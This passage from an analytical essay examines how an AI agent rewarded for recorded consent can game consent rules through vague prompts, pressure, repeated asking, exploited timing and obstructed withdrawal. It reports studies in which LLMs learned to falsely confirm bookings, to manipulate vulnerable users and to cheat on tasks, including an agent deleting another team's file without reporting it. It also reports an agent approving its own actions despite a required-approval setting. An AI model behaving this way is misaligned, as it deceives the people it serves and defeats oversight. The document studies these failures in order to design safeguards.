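Suppose that, for the genetic test in Dana's file, her stake is 6, her sister's is 3 and her brother's is 1. Dana and her brother agree, and her sister refuses. The share in favour is 0.7, which meets a threshold of two thirds but not unanimity. When the threshold θ is 1, the brother's veto is as strong as Dana's, despite his smaller stake. If the sister had not replied, the share would be 0.7 if silence counts as refusal and 1 if it counts as agreement. A threshold of 0.8 would then be met only if silence counts as agreement, and Farzulla recommends reporting the case as unresolved.

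Lower thresholds conflict with the idea of consent as a waiver. If the three stakes were 4, 3 and 3, a threshold of 0.6 would let the brother and sister authorize sending the file over Dana's objection. They cannot lift a duty the assistant owes her, so the assistant would wrong her by sending it. Farzulla accepts that a lower threshold binds some people without their authorization.

The rule takes *consent_i* from a record of what someone did. Farzulla says that such a record does not show whether the act was informed, competent or uncoerced, and calls these "constitutive questions for consent" that need a further theory. Few formal models are so clear about what their main variable omits. An agent can fill in *Anumati*'s entry for understanding without understanding anything, but under Farzulla's caveat, a *consent_i* of 1 is clearly not evidence that Dana understood the prompt.

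Farzulla also wants analysts to examine who decided which options were available. Someone who picks the less harmful of two imposed alternatives may authorize that choice without authorizing the removal of other options. On this view, a Facebook user who chose personalised ads over a monthly fee might have consented to the ads, but not to Meta's decision to offer only those two options.

Farzulla distinguishes three problems that can keep the rule from giving a clear yes: someone with a stake may have refused, the evidence may be too poor to establish whether they agreed, or someone may have used real consent outside its terms. Sharing Dana's file with the partner firm is an example of the third. Her tap under sedation is an example of the second if anyone has reason to doubt it, but otherwise the record still shows her consent as a 1. Under the unanimity rule, an analyst cannot verify that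 a decision was authorized while any affected person's consent is unknown. A developer could apply the same standard to capacity by storing "unknown" until there is evidence that Dana was alert when she tapped yes.

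## How an optimizing agent games a consent rule

The formal models take Dana's yes or no as given, and their rules determine what follows. But the assistant chooses how to ask. The consent rule lets it act only after a recorded yes and does not restrict how it gets one. If its developer rewards it for completed tasks, the way it asks affects how much reward it earns.

### A reward for every yes

Let *m* be a way of asking, which includes the wording, the layout, the moment and the person. Suppose an act earns the assistant 10 and a request costs it 1. The expected reward of asking in way *m* is

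R(m) = 10 · Pr(yes | m) − 1.

The chance of a yes has two parts:

Pr(yes | m) = Pr(yes and valid | m) + Pr(yes and invalid | m).

R(m) weights both parts equally. If a new version of the prompt loses ten valid consents and gains eleven invalid ones, R(m) rises, so the assistant will switch to that version. The assistant still satisfies G(act → (¬withdraw S grant)), because it never acts without a yes.

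Optimization can also improve a prompt. If many people refuse only because the wording confuses them, a clearer version will get more yeses, and the assistant will adopt it. But the assistant will switch to a misleading version once it finds one that gets even more.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. A program could try 1,000 versions of a prompt on a few hundred people each and keep the version with the highest acceptance rate. That version might omit that Northway keeps files for ten years. The program would then have found an effective omission even though it contains no information about files, insurers or what Dana believes.

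Very simple learning systems have produced similar results in simulation. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes an experiment by Evans and Kasirzadeh with a recommender that used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation. The simulated users became more polarized when they saw opposing political views, and the recommender learned to use this to change their preferences. A language model can represent what Dana believes, so it could also mislead her deliberately. But a developer who looks only for deliberate deception would miss cases where selection alone produced the misleading prompt.

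### Honest, vague and pressing requests

Suppose the assistant can ask for consent by explaining honestly what will happen, showing a vague prompt, or pressing people to agree. The figures here are invented.

| Request | People who say yes | Valid share of yeses | Expected reward | Valid acts per 100 requests | Invalid acts per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 95% | 3.0 | 38 | 2 |
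| Vague | 85% | 30% | 7.5 | 25.5 | 59.5 |
| Pressing | 92% | 10% | 8.2 | 9.2 | 82.8 |

The assistant chooses the pressing request because it gets the highest reward, even though it produces the fewest valid consents. The reward depends only on the acceptance rate, so the assistant would make the same choice even if none of the 92 yeses were valid.

The developer could add a penalty. Let *L* be the amount the assistant loses, on average, for each act based on invalid consent. The expected rewards become:

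- honest: 3 − 0.02L
- vague: 7.5 − 0.595L
- pressing: 8.2 − 0.828L

Pressing and vague requests earn the same when 0.7 = 0.233L, so L ≈ 3.0. Vague and honest requests earn the same when 4.5 = 0.575L, so L ≈ 7.8. Pressing requests therefore earn the most when L is below about 3.0, vague requests when L is between about 3.0 and 7.8, and honest requests when L is above about 7.8.

| Penalty *L* | Honest | Vague | Pressing | Best choice |
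|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 | Pressing |
| 2 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 6.5 | Pressing |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 | Vague |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.6 | −0.1 | Honest |

A penalty of 5, half of what an act earns, only makes the assistant switch from pressuring people to misleading them. More than half of all requests would still lead to an invalid act.

The size of the penalty that makes honesty pay depends on what the dishonest request does to valid consents. Suppose that, compared with honesty, it produces *n* more invalid acts per 100 requests and *v* more valid ones. Honesty then earns more if

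L > 10 · (1 + v/n).

For the vague prompt, *n* is 57.5 and *v* is −12.5, because the prompt loses some of the people who would have agreed validly. The threshold is therefore below 10. If a dishonest request produced more valid consents as well as more invalid ones, the penalty would have to exceed the assistant's full gain from an act.

*L* is also an average over all invalid acts, including undiscovered ones. If auditors discover one in twenty, the fine for each discovered act has to exceed about 157, more than 15 times what the act earns.

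The problem gets worse if some requests are harder to catch than others. Dana can complain about being pestered, but not about a fact she never learned. Suppose the fine is 50, and auditors discover 10 per cent of the invalid acts that follow honest or pressing requests but only 2 per cent of those that follow vague ones. The expected rewards are then 2.9 for honest requests, 4.1 for pressing ones and 6.9 for vague ones, so the fine has made the least detectable form of invalid consent the most rewarding. Some training methods try to remove the incentive instead of outweighing it with a penalty.

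### One form of gaming for each condition

Each of the five validity conditions has a corresponding form of gaming.

| Condition | Form of gaming | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Leaving out facts that make people refuse | The prompt mentions the quote but not the ten years |
| Competent | Choosing the moment or the person | The assistant asks Dana when she is exhausted |
| Uncoerced | Insistence and defaults | It asks again after every refusal, or preselects "agree" |
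| Within scope | Making a broad request and stretching it later | Dana agrees to "sharing information to save you money", which later includes marketing |
| Not withdrawn | Obstructing withdrawal | To stop the sharing, Dana has to telephone during office hours |

An agent can learn when to ask for consent without any concept of capacity. If Dana agrees to 40 per cent of requests at noon and 70 per cent at midnight, the assistant only has to learn that midnight requests are approved more often. Requiring fixed wording for the prompt doesn't prevent this, because the assistant can still choose when to show it. It could also save its broadest request for the end of a long series of prompts, when approval fatigue makes Dana more likely to agree.

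Insistence can make even an honest prompt objectionable. Suppose the honest request has a 40 per cent chance of success each time, however often Dana has refused. After a refusal, asking again costs 1 and brings in 4 on average, so the assistant gains by asking again. It would stop only if the chance of a yes fell below 10 per cent. If it asks up to five times, the chance of at least one yes is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92,

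which equals the success rate of the pressing prompt. Each message is accurate and polite. The consent rule permits the act after the final yes, because it puts no limit on how many refusals came before. A log that includes refusals would at least contain evidence of the insistence.

Obstructing withdrawal can be worth more than obtaining a new consent. Suppose the assistant earns 10 points for every month a consent remains in force, and 20 per cent of people withdraw each month. A consent then lasts five months on average and earns 50 points. If making the withdrawal setting hard to find reduces monthly withdrawals to 10 per cent, a consent lasts ten months on average and earns 100 points.

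Researchers who study websites have found similar forms. *Dark patterns* are interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. According to *Cookiescanner* (2023), Gray and colleagues sorted them into five strategies:

- nagging, which interrupts what the person is doing
- obstruction, which makes a process harder
- sneaking, which hides information
- interface interference, which makes some options more prominent than others
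- forced action, which requires people to do something before they can use a function

None of these is specifically about finding people who cannot weigh a request. A website has little scope to find them because it usually shows everyone the same pop-up. An assistant that can read Dana's calendar and messages has much more scope to tell when she cannot weigh a request.

### Cookie banners

This argument applies to real agents only if the way someone asks changes how often people agree, some of the additional agreements are invalid, and AI systems that optimize for agreement find such ways of asking. Experiments on consent show that the way of asking affects how often people agree. They provide only indirect evidence that some of the additional agreements are invalid, because they record people's answers but seldom test whether those answers were valid. The claim that AI systems find such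 ways of asking is an inference from experiments with other signals, such as user ratings and automated tests.

The experiments on consent mostly concern cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask to track a website's visitors. People who design these banners optimize the same signal that an AI agent would. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) collected the designs of 680 pop-ups, all supplied by five firms, from the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK in September 2019. They checked three minimum conditions drawn from European law: visitors must give consent by a clear action, refusing everything must be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box may start out ticked.

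Only 11.8 per cent of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, and 56 per cent ticked optional boxes in advance. About a third treated something other than an explicit answer as consent, and 17 per cent treated visiting the site as consent. Sites that count every visit as consent have a 100 per cent acceptance rate without needing to persuade anyone.

Some sites went further and falsified the record. Nouwens and colleagues cite research by Matte, Bielova and Santos, who found that 12.3 per cent of 1,426 sites reported consent to advertisers before the visitor had made a choice. In gaming, by contrast, the visitor really does say yes. Comparing the log with what visitors clicked would expose a false entry, but not a yes that a misleading prompt had produced.

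In *Circumvention by design*, Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020) examined 300 consent notices from news websites by hand and found that these also contained many designs that circumvent the intent of the GDPR. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that 297 of the 300 used dark patterns. The most common were interface interference, in 45 per cent of the notices, and obstruction, in 43 per cent.

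Nouwens and colleagues tested how the design of consent pop-ups affects people's answers. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted pop-ups into the websites they normally visited. Each person saw eight designs four times, for a total of 1,280 answers. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, while adding detailed controls to the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the pop-up blocked the page or appeared as a banner made no difference to acceptance.

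The same people saw every design, so differences between groups can't explain these results. Participants' views about tracking presumably didn't change whenever a button disappeared, so a good share of the extra yeses came from the layout. It is less clear which validity condition those yeses failed. Some participants may not have realized that they could refuse on another page. Others may have known but decided that refusing wasn't worth two more clicks, and two clicks are a weak form of pressure at most.

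The GDPR also requires consent to be specific, but people agreed to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of the 1,280 answers. On the real websites, the median list of companies that might receive data had 315 names. The average set of descriptions would have taken about half an hour to read.

Forty participants, most of them students, are too few to establish the exact size of these effects, but a larger set of experiments by Utz and colleagues had similar results. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* reports that such work has covered more than 80,000 users and found strong effects of highlighting and preselection. Nouwens and colleagues report that acceptance in Utz's experiments rose from 0.16 per cent to 83.55 per cent when options were preselected. Some of those who accepted may not have minded being tracked, but hardly any of them would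 have ticked the boxes themselves. A program that optimizes acceptance would need very little data to discover that preselection increases it.

The 2019 figures don't show why websites used these designs. Nouwens and colleagues mention that site owners might have chosen them, suppliers might have encouraged them, or the sites might have been running old versions. But the incentive was plain, as QuantCast, one of the largest suppliers, reported a consent rate of over 90 per cent, based on a billion users.

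### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a language model optimizes for people's approval. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its design is still useful because every step is visible:

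1. The model talks to a simulated user, played by another language model, which rates each reply from 1 to 10.
2. A program selects the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.
3. Training makes replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.
4. The process repeats with the new model until the ratings stop rising.

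The model had ordinary safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. Williams and colleagues then trained it in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings.

In one setting, users asked the model to book flights, hotels, restaurants or events. The booking software always returned an error, which users couldn't see, and they gave low ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather at the destination.

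The setting closest to consent involved users who were unsure whether to do something risky, such as gambling or skipping medication. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. This is the first form of gaming in the table, applied to a user's decision about their own conduct. But the simulation rewarded this omission, because users who took the risk had a good experience and then rated later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but argue that a model could still learn the behaviour from a small group of users for whom it was true.

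They tested that idea in a setting that resembled therapy. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom they called "gameable", rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. The gameable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model still learned to identify them and encourage their habits, while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the profiles did not describe them as gullible.

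A small calculation illustrates why a developer could miss this in a consent system. Suppose 98 people in 100 dislike pressure, and agree to 40 per cent of honest requests but only 20 per cent when pressed. The other two also agree to 40 per cent of honest requests, but they always agree when pressed.

| Policy | Overall acceptance | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 40.0% | 3.00 |
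| Pressing with everyone | 21.6% | 1.16 |
| Pressing only with the two | 41.2% | 3.12 |

An agent that must treat everyone alike will be honest, but one that can tell people apart earns slightly more by pressuring the two who cannot resist. This raises the overall acceptance rate by only 1.2 percentage points, and a random check of 30 conversations would miss both of them more than half the time.

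The researchers' attempts to prevent the manipulation had mixed results. Using a second model to remove problematic conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect. The penalty of 5 in the earlier example similarly eliminates pressing but leaves vagueness. Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

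Williams and colleagues also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had not involved written reasoning. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. The equivalent in a consent system would be an agent logging that it kept a prompt short to avoid worrying Dana, when it did so because short prompts got more yeses.

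Similar behaviour appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the experiments involved no real users. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human evaluators' judgments can teach models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. This makes it less likely that the effect is a product of simulation, although the evaluators were rating answers rather than giving permission to act.

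### Cheating in current models

Recent tests show that current models also exploit acceptance checks, at very different rates. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

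Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It met the literal goal by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and it did not report the deletion.

A low score on the benchmark is encouraging because it shows that a capable agent need not exploit every weakness in a check, but the benchmark does not measure consent. A model with a low score could still write consent prompts that get too many yeses, because a slightly vague sentence doesn't cross an obvious boundary the way deleting another team's file does. Gray Swan also has a benchmark for dark patterns, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7 per cent. That benchmark is closer to consent, but a manipulative design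 does not by itself show that anyone's agreement was invalid.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on tasks with visible tests and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions stated that work passing the tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. That instruction resembles telling an assistant that it may act once the log contains a yes. Both make passing a check sufficient for approval, and in both cases the agent can influence the result. Unlike a software test, however, a person asked for consent can ask questions or walk away.

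Vaid also found that agents copied their teammates' cheating. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, and 34 per cent still did so when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record.

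If consent requests spread in the same way, an agent could start gaming a consent rule without any further training. Suppose several of Northway's agents share a record of past requests and customers' answers. One agent writes a request that leaves out the ten years, and customers accept it. The request is marked as successful in the record, which gives the other agents a reason to copy it.

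## What a specification can require beyond the signal

Northway's agents could copy the misleading request because their rule required only a recorded yes. A developer can require more, but every added requirement takes away some of what makes a recorded yes useful.

### The case for relying on a yes

A signal is easy to collect, and everyone can examine it. If Dana says the prompt never appeared, she, Northway and a regulator can look at the same log entry and argue about it. They would find it much harder to dispute an assistant's private estimate that she was 93 per cent likely to have understood.

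Second-guessing a clear yes can also be paternalistic. Suppose Dana has read that Northway keeps files for ten years, doesn't mind, and taps yes. If the assistant holds the file back because it thinks ten years is too long, it overrides her on a decision that is hers. Doubting whether she understood is different from doubting whether she chose well, but a program can easily go from one to the other, since a choice that looks foolish is some evidence of a misunderstanding.

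Jorgensen Bolinger gives a deeper argument, based on moral risk. Arnold asks a surgeon, Beth, for an operation that would improve his life but isn't necessary. If Beth could permissibly operate only when Arnold really wanted the operation, she would risk seriously wronging him, because people are often wrong about what they want and Arnold might not even be sincere. She could reasonably refuse, and Arnold would lose an operation he wanted. Consent solves this problem by letting Arnold take on the risk himself, but only if Beth can tell that he has consented. What he says and does must therefore ordinarily be enough for consent, whatever he privately intended.

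Jorgensen Bolinger limits which behaviour can have this effect. People in the community must generally know that it signals consent, and they must be able to avoid it without undue burden. Saying "feel free to borrow my car, the key is by the door" meets both conditions, so a flatmate who takes the car does no wrong even if the owner spoke absent-mindedly. But suppose a nurse hands a doctor a consent form that, through some mix-up, the patient never signed. The doctor has excellent evidence of consent and is not to blame for operating, but still wrongs the patient and owes compensation, because the patient did nothing to cause the mistake.

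Jorgensen Bolinger mostly sets aside ignorance and coercion to ask whether consent requires an intention. If Dana accidentally hits a clearly labelled "yes" and doesn't correct it, the argument supports treating her as having consented, but not as informed.

It also assumes that the recipient is trying in good faith to find out what the other person wants. Jorgensen Bolinger argues that when a recipient threatens someone into saying yes, the signal fails both because the recipient has reason to think the yes doesn't express agreement and because the recipient has made it too hard to avoid. A recipient who words the request to get as many yeses as possible is in a milder version of the same position. In the invented figures used earlier, 40 people in 100 agreed to an honest request and 85 to a vague one, so at least 45 of those 85 yeses depended on the wording. A developer with these figures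 can't reasonably tell Dana that her tap settled the matter.

Somebody has to word the question, and no wording is perfectly neutral, so a rule that a recipient may never rely on a signal it has shaped would be too strict. A better test seems to be how much the answer depended on the shaping. The developer can reasonably rely on the tap if a plainer prompt would have got nearly the same answers, but needs something besides the tap if a plainer prompt would have halved acceptance.

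### Rules on the request

The most direct addition is to regulate how the agent asks. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, built a program called Cosmic that checks web forms against consent requirements in the GDPR. A language model reads a site's privacy policy to find the purposes for which the site says it needs consent. A web agent then looks for the matching forms, and language models turn each form into a list of facts, such as "this checkbox is already ticked". Finally, a logic program applies fixed rules to the facts. The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from old ones, and one of them is

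P₈(E) ⇐ P₂(_, _, E), ¬Selected(E).

In words, element E passes if it is a selectable element that expresses consent and nobody has selected it in advance.

Cosmic has nine such properties. Suppose Northway's form reads "Tick this box to agree that Northway Insurance may process your data for actuarial risk stratification. You may withdraw at any time", with an empty box and a submit button below.

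| | Property | Northway's form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text names an action that gives consent, and the form has an element for it | "Tick this box", with a box |
| 2 | A selectable element represents agreement | The box |
| 3 | The form has a single purpose, so submitting it shows consent | One purpose, one submit button |
| 4 | Each element covers only one purpose | The box covers one |
| 5 | The form mentions that people can withdraw | "You may withdraw at any time" |
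| 6 | The form names the company responsible for the data | Northway Insurance |
| 7 | The form states a purpose | "Actuarial risk stratification" |
| 8 | No consent box starts out selected | The box is empty |
| 9 | The request asks people to opt in, not to opt out | "Tick this box to agree" |

The first three properties are alternatives, so a form needs to satisfy only one of them. Northway's form satisfies all nine, yet Dana may have no idea what it means. The GDPR requires clear and plain language, but none of the nine properties covers that. None covers how long the company keeps the data either, so checking the form against them would not reveal that it omits the ten-year retention period.

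Li and colleagues ran Cosmic on 5,823 websites, found 3,598 consent forms, and report violations on 94.1 per cent of them. About 90 per cent of the forms failed to mention withdrawal, by far the most common violation. The true violation rate may be lower, because human checkers found only 125 violations in 150 randomly chosen forms, so at most 83 per cent of those forms had one. Cosmic agreed with the checkers almost every time, so the gap probably comes from a difference between the sample and the full set, which Li and colleagues don't explain. On either figure, most forms fail requirements that a developer could meet in an afternoon.

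A form can also include the required information and still fail in practice. Of 51 forms that mentioned withdrawal, 10 put the information in small print, in faint colours or far from the request. Cosmic analyses only the interface, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't detect whether the company respects a refusal or whether the withdrawal link works.

Rules can also govern how often an agent asks. EU governments agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR and the cookie rules on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Under this position, a website would have to wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. It isn't law, because the European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position. A developer could write the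 same limit for an agent as

G(ask → ¬O₄ refuse),

where O₄ means "at least once in the last four months".

This rule works unusually well because the agent's own log records both *ask* and *refuse* as events. In the earlier example, asking up to five times raised the chance of a yes from 40 to 92 per cent. With a four-month wait, five requests would take at least 16 months. The agent could still evade the limit by asking for something slightly different each time, so the developer has to decide which requests count as the same.

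Rules about how an agent requests consent can reliably remove tricks that someone has already identified, but the agent can still search for any wording, moment or person the rules don't cover. The rules can also require the request to include useful facts, as the Cumulative Consent Ledger does for an agent's next action, but they can't establish that anyone has taken those facts in.

### The burden of proof

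The law can also deal with what nobody can see by deciding who loses if the evidence is missing. Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Freely given consent is uncoerced, and specific consent has a definite scope. The definition doesn't mention capacity.

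Article 7 requires the company to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. If the request for consent is part of a longer document, it must stand out from the rest. When judging whether consent was free, authorities must take particular account of whether the company made a service conditional on data that the service doesn't need.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), applied these rules to a signed contract in *Orange România SA v ANSPDCP* (2020). In March 2018, the telephone company Orange România attached copies of customers' identity documents to their contracts. A clause in the contracts stated that the customer had been informed of this and had agreed to it. Romania's data protection authority fined the company and ordered it to destroy the copies because Orange had not shown that the customers had validly consented.

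Orange's sales agents had ticked the box beside the clause in many of the contracts before the customers signed. Orange replied that its agents had first explained the purpose and the choice, and had ticked the box only after the customer agreed aloud. On the communicative account, that conversation could have been valid consent. The dispute was about whether the contract proved that the conversation had taken place.

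The CJEU held that a signature under a ticked box doesn't prove consent on its own, when nothing confirms that the customer had "actually read and digested" the clause. It described three circumstances, any one of which prevents such a contract from demonstrating valid consent:

- The company ticked the box before the customer signed.
- The terms could mislead customers into thinking that they had to agree in order to get the contract.
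- Customers who refused had to complete an extra form recording their refusal.

Orange did give contracts to people who refused consent, but the contracts didn't say it would, and its procedures required those people to sign a separate refusal form. The court left the Romanian court to establish the remaining facts and didn't hold that a signed contract can never prove consent. A box that the customer had ticked personally would be better evidence.

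The equivalent rule for an agent is to treat each validity condition as unmet until the log contains evidence for it. The rule doesn't make anything newly observable, but it stops Northway from benefiting from gaps in the log. Northway therefore has a reason to collect better evidence, such as a copy of the exact screen she saw and her answer to a question about it.

Companies may instead respond by collecting better paperwork. Orange's contracts also had customers declare that the company had provided all the information they needed for free and specific consent. A customer who hasn't read the contract will sign that declaration as readily as the rest of it. An agent that needs an entry marked *understood* can likewise add a second button, which most people will tap as they did the first.

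Some of the conditions are also hard or intrusive to prove. To show that Dana was competent, Northway might have to examine her medical records before she has agreed to share them. None of its records could show that her employer hadn't threatened her. If conclusive proof were required, the assistant could never act, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

The remedy can also come too late. Orange could destroy its photocopies, but Northway can't forget a diagnosis that it has already used to set a price. A burden of proof protects Dana best if the assistant checks the evidence before it sends anything.

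### A probability of valid consent

The amount of evidence of consent that a specification requires could depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Jorgensen Bolinger argues that when a mistake would be serious and would mainly harm the consenter, the recipient must not rely on a moderately strong signal if a much stronger one is easily available. Flirting is weak evidence that someone would agree to sex, and since it is easy to ask, nobody may act on flirting alone. A friend who lends a car can be more casual, because the loss is smaller and easier to put right.

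A developer can turn this into a number. Let *q* be the probability that Dana's consent is valid, *b* the benefit to her if the assistant acts on valid consent, and *h* the harm to her if it acts on invalid consent. Acting is better for her on average than doing nothing if

q · b > (1 − q) · h,

which rearranges to

q > h / (b + h).

The threshold is 50 per cent if the harm equals the benefit, 90 per cent if the harm is nine times the benefit, and 99 per cent if it is ninety-nine times the benefit. The assistant can therefore order Dana's lunch on fairly weak evidence but needs much stronger evidence before it sends her health records.

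The threshold depends heavily on whose benefit the developer counts. If *b* is 1 and *h* is 9, the threshold is 90 per cent. If the developer adds 8 to *b* for Northway's profit, the threshold drops to 50 per cent, and Dana has less protection because Northway gains more.

Some people will object to the whole calculation, because benefits to others can't cancel a wrong to one person. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the assistant might wrong as many as one person in ten. The objection has force, but only a ban on sending would wrong no one. A threshold at least makes the developer state how many mistakes are acceptable.

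Here is one calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people who tap yes on Northway's prompt consent validly. That is below the 90 per cent threshold, so the assistant asks Dana how long Northway will keep her file. Of those whose consent is valid, 90 per cent answer correctly. Of the others, 30 per cent do. If Dana answers correctly, Bayes' theorem gives

Pr(valid | correct) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.92.

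The assistant may now send the file. If she answers wrongly, the probability falls to 0.08 / 0.22, or about 0.36, and the assistant should explain the point again and start over.

The question helps only with some kinds of invalid consent. A woman whose employer has threatened her will remember the ten years as well as anyone. If every invalid yes came from threats, the two groups would answer equally well and a correct answer would leave the probability at 80 per cent, so evidence about pressure has to come from another source.

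The test would also make the assistant delay some people who consent validly. Of 1,000 people who tap yes, 80 would be validly consenting but get the answer wrong. A developer who used age or a diagnosis as evidence would impose such delays mostly on older or ill people, many of whom are competent.

An assistant rewarded for each act can also game this estimate. Suppose it learns to let people guess until they are right and to log only the last answer. Everyone now passes, so a correct answer is no longer evidence of anything, but the program still computes 92 per cent.

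| Of 1,000 people who tap yes | One attempt | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant acts | 780 | 1,000 |
| Valid consents among these | 720 | 800 |
| Invalid consents among these | 60 | 200 |
| Estimated share valid | 92% | 92% |
| Actual share valid | 92% | 80% |

If the developer logs every attempt, the assistant might discover that a hint in the previous sentence works just as well. Independent interviews with a random sample of users would show that the estimate had drifted, but only after some people had been wronged. It would be safer if the assistant could not choose the questions and a separate program calculated the probability.

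The estimate should also only be able to block an act, never to stand in for a yes. Otherwise the assistant would be acting on presumed consent. Something close to this already happens. When Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents in mid-2026, they set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and it sometimes approved its own actions without telling the user. In one case it created an email draft, and when they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. Creating a draft is harmless, and the inference may well have been right. But the user had chosen a setting that promised a question. A developer can write the safer version as

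G(send → ((¬withdraw S grant) ∧ q ≥ h / (b + h))),

so that the assistant needs both an actual yes that Dana hasn't withdrawn and enough evidence that it is valid. It should compute *q* again just before it acts, in case one of the events that call for renewed consent has occurred.

### Removing the gain from a yes

The additions so far leave the assistant with a reason to look for ways around them. A penalty for invalid consent can outweigh that reason, but only if it is large enough and auditors catch enough cases. The developer can instead ensure that whoever asks for consent has nothing to gain from the answer.

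If a separate agent asks Dana for consent and gets the same reward whether she says yes or no, it gains nothing by pressing or misleading her. It also gains nothing by being honest or explaining the request well, so this arrangement still needs rules about what the request must contain. If the agent's developer rewards it for each request, it will also ask too often.

The beneficiary can also regain its influence by choosing the asker, much as websites choose who supplies their cookie pop-ups. If Northway can choose among several asking agents, it will be tempted to hire the one that gets the most yeses. To prevent this, Dana or someone acting for her would have to choose the asker. The asker also depends on Northway for the facts, so it can't warn Dana about the ten years if Northway never mentions them.

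The European Commission had proposed something similar for cookies. Websites would have had to honour consent choices that a browser sends automatically, so a person could have answered once instead of on every site. Rijo reports that the Council's position deletes this duty. Some browser makers also sell advertising, so they are not neutral either, but the sites that profit from the answer would at least no longer have designed the question.

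Research on agent permissions has mostly ignored this problem. Michael and Roesner found that 20 of the 21 proposals they reviewed assume the company providing the agent is benign. Most of the proposals protect users from hidden instructions in a web page or from the model's own mistakes, and would do little about a provider that earns money each time a user says yes.

### Approval that the agent cannot influence

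A developer can also change what the agent learns from. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can influence the feedback used to train them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the agent is scored on each action it takes. If an action leads people to give higher scores, the agent learns to take it for that reason.

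Decoupled approval breaks the link by drawing two actions independently from the agent's current policy (its probabilities of choosing each action). The agent carries out one, *a*, and a supervisor scores the other, *k*. Training uses only that score. If *a* inflates scores, it can still raise the score of *k*, but this gives *a* no special advantage over other actions.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant can ask people honestly or press them. Its supervisor thinks the honest request deserves 8 points and the pressing one 3. Pressing also flusters the supervisor, who then adds 10 points to the next rating. The assistant currently uses each method half the time, so under decoupled approval each method's rating is inflated by 5 points on average.

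| Request | Deserved score | Score in ordinary training | Average score in decoupled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 8 | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| Pressing | 3 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 + 5 = 8 |

Ordinary training teaches the assistant to press, and decoupled training teaches it to be honest.

The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the deserved score for *k*, *c* the inflation that the action *a* causes, and π(k) the probability that the policy chooses *k*. The method changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the observed score times ∇ log π(k), the direction that makes *k* more likely. Because the program draws *a* and *k* independently, the average change is

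E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)].

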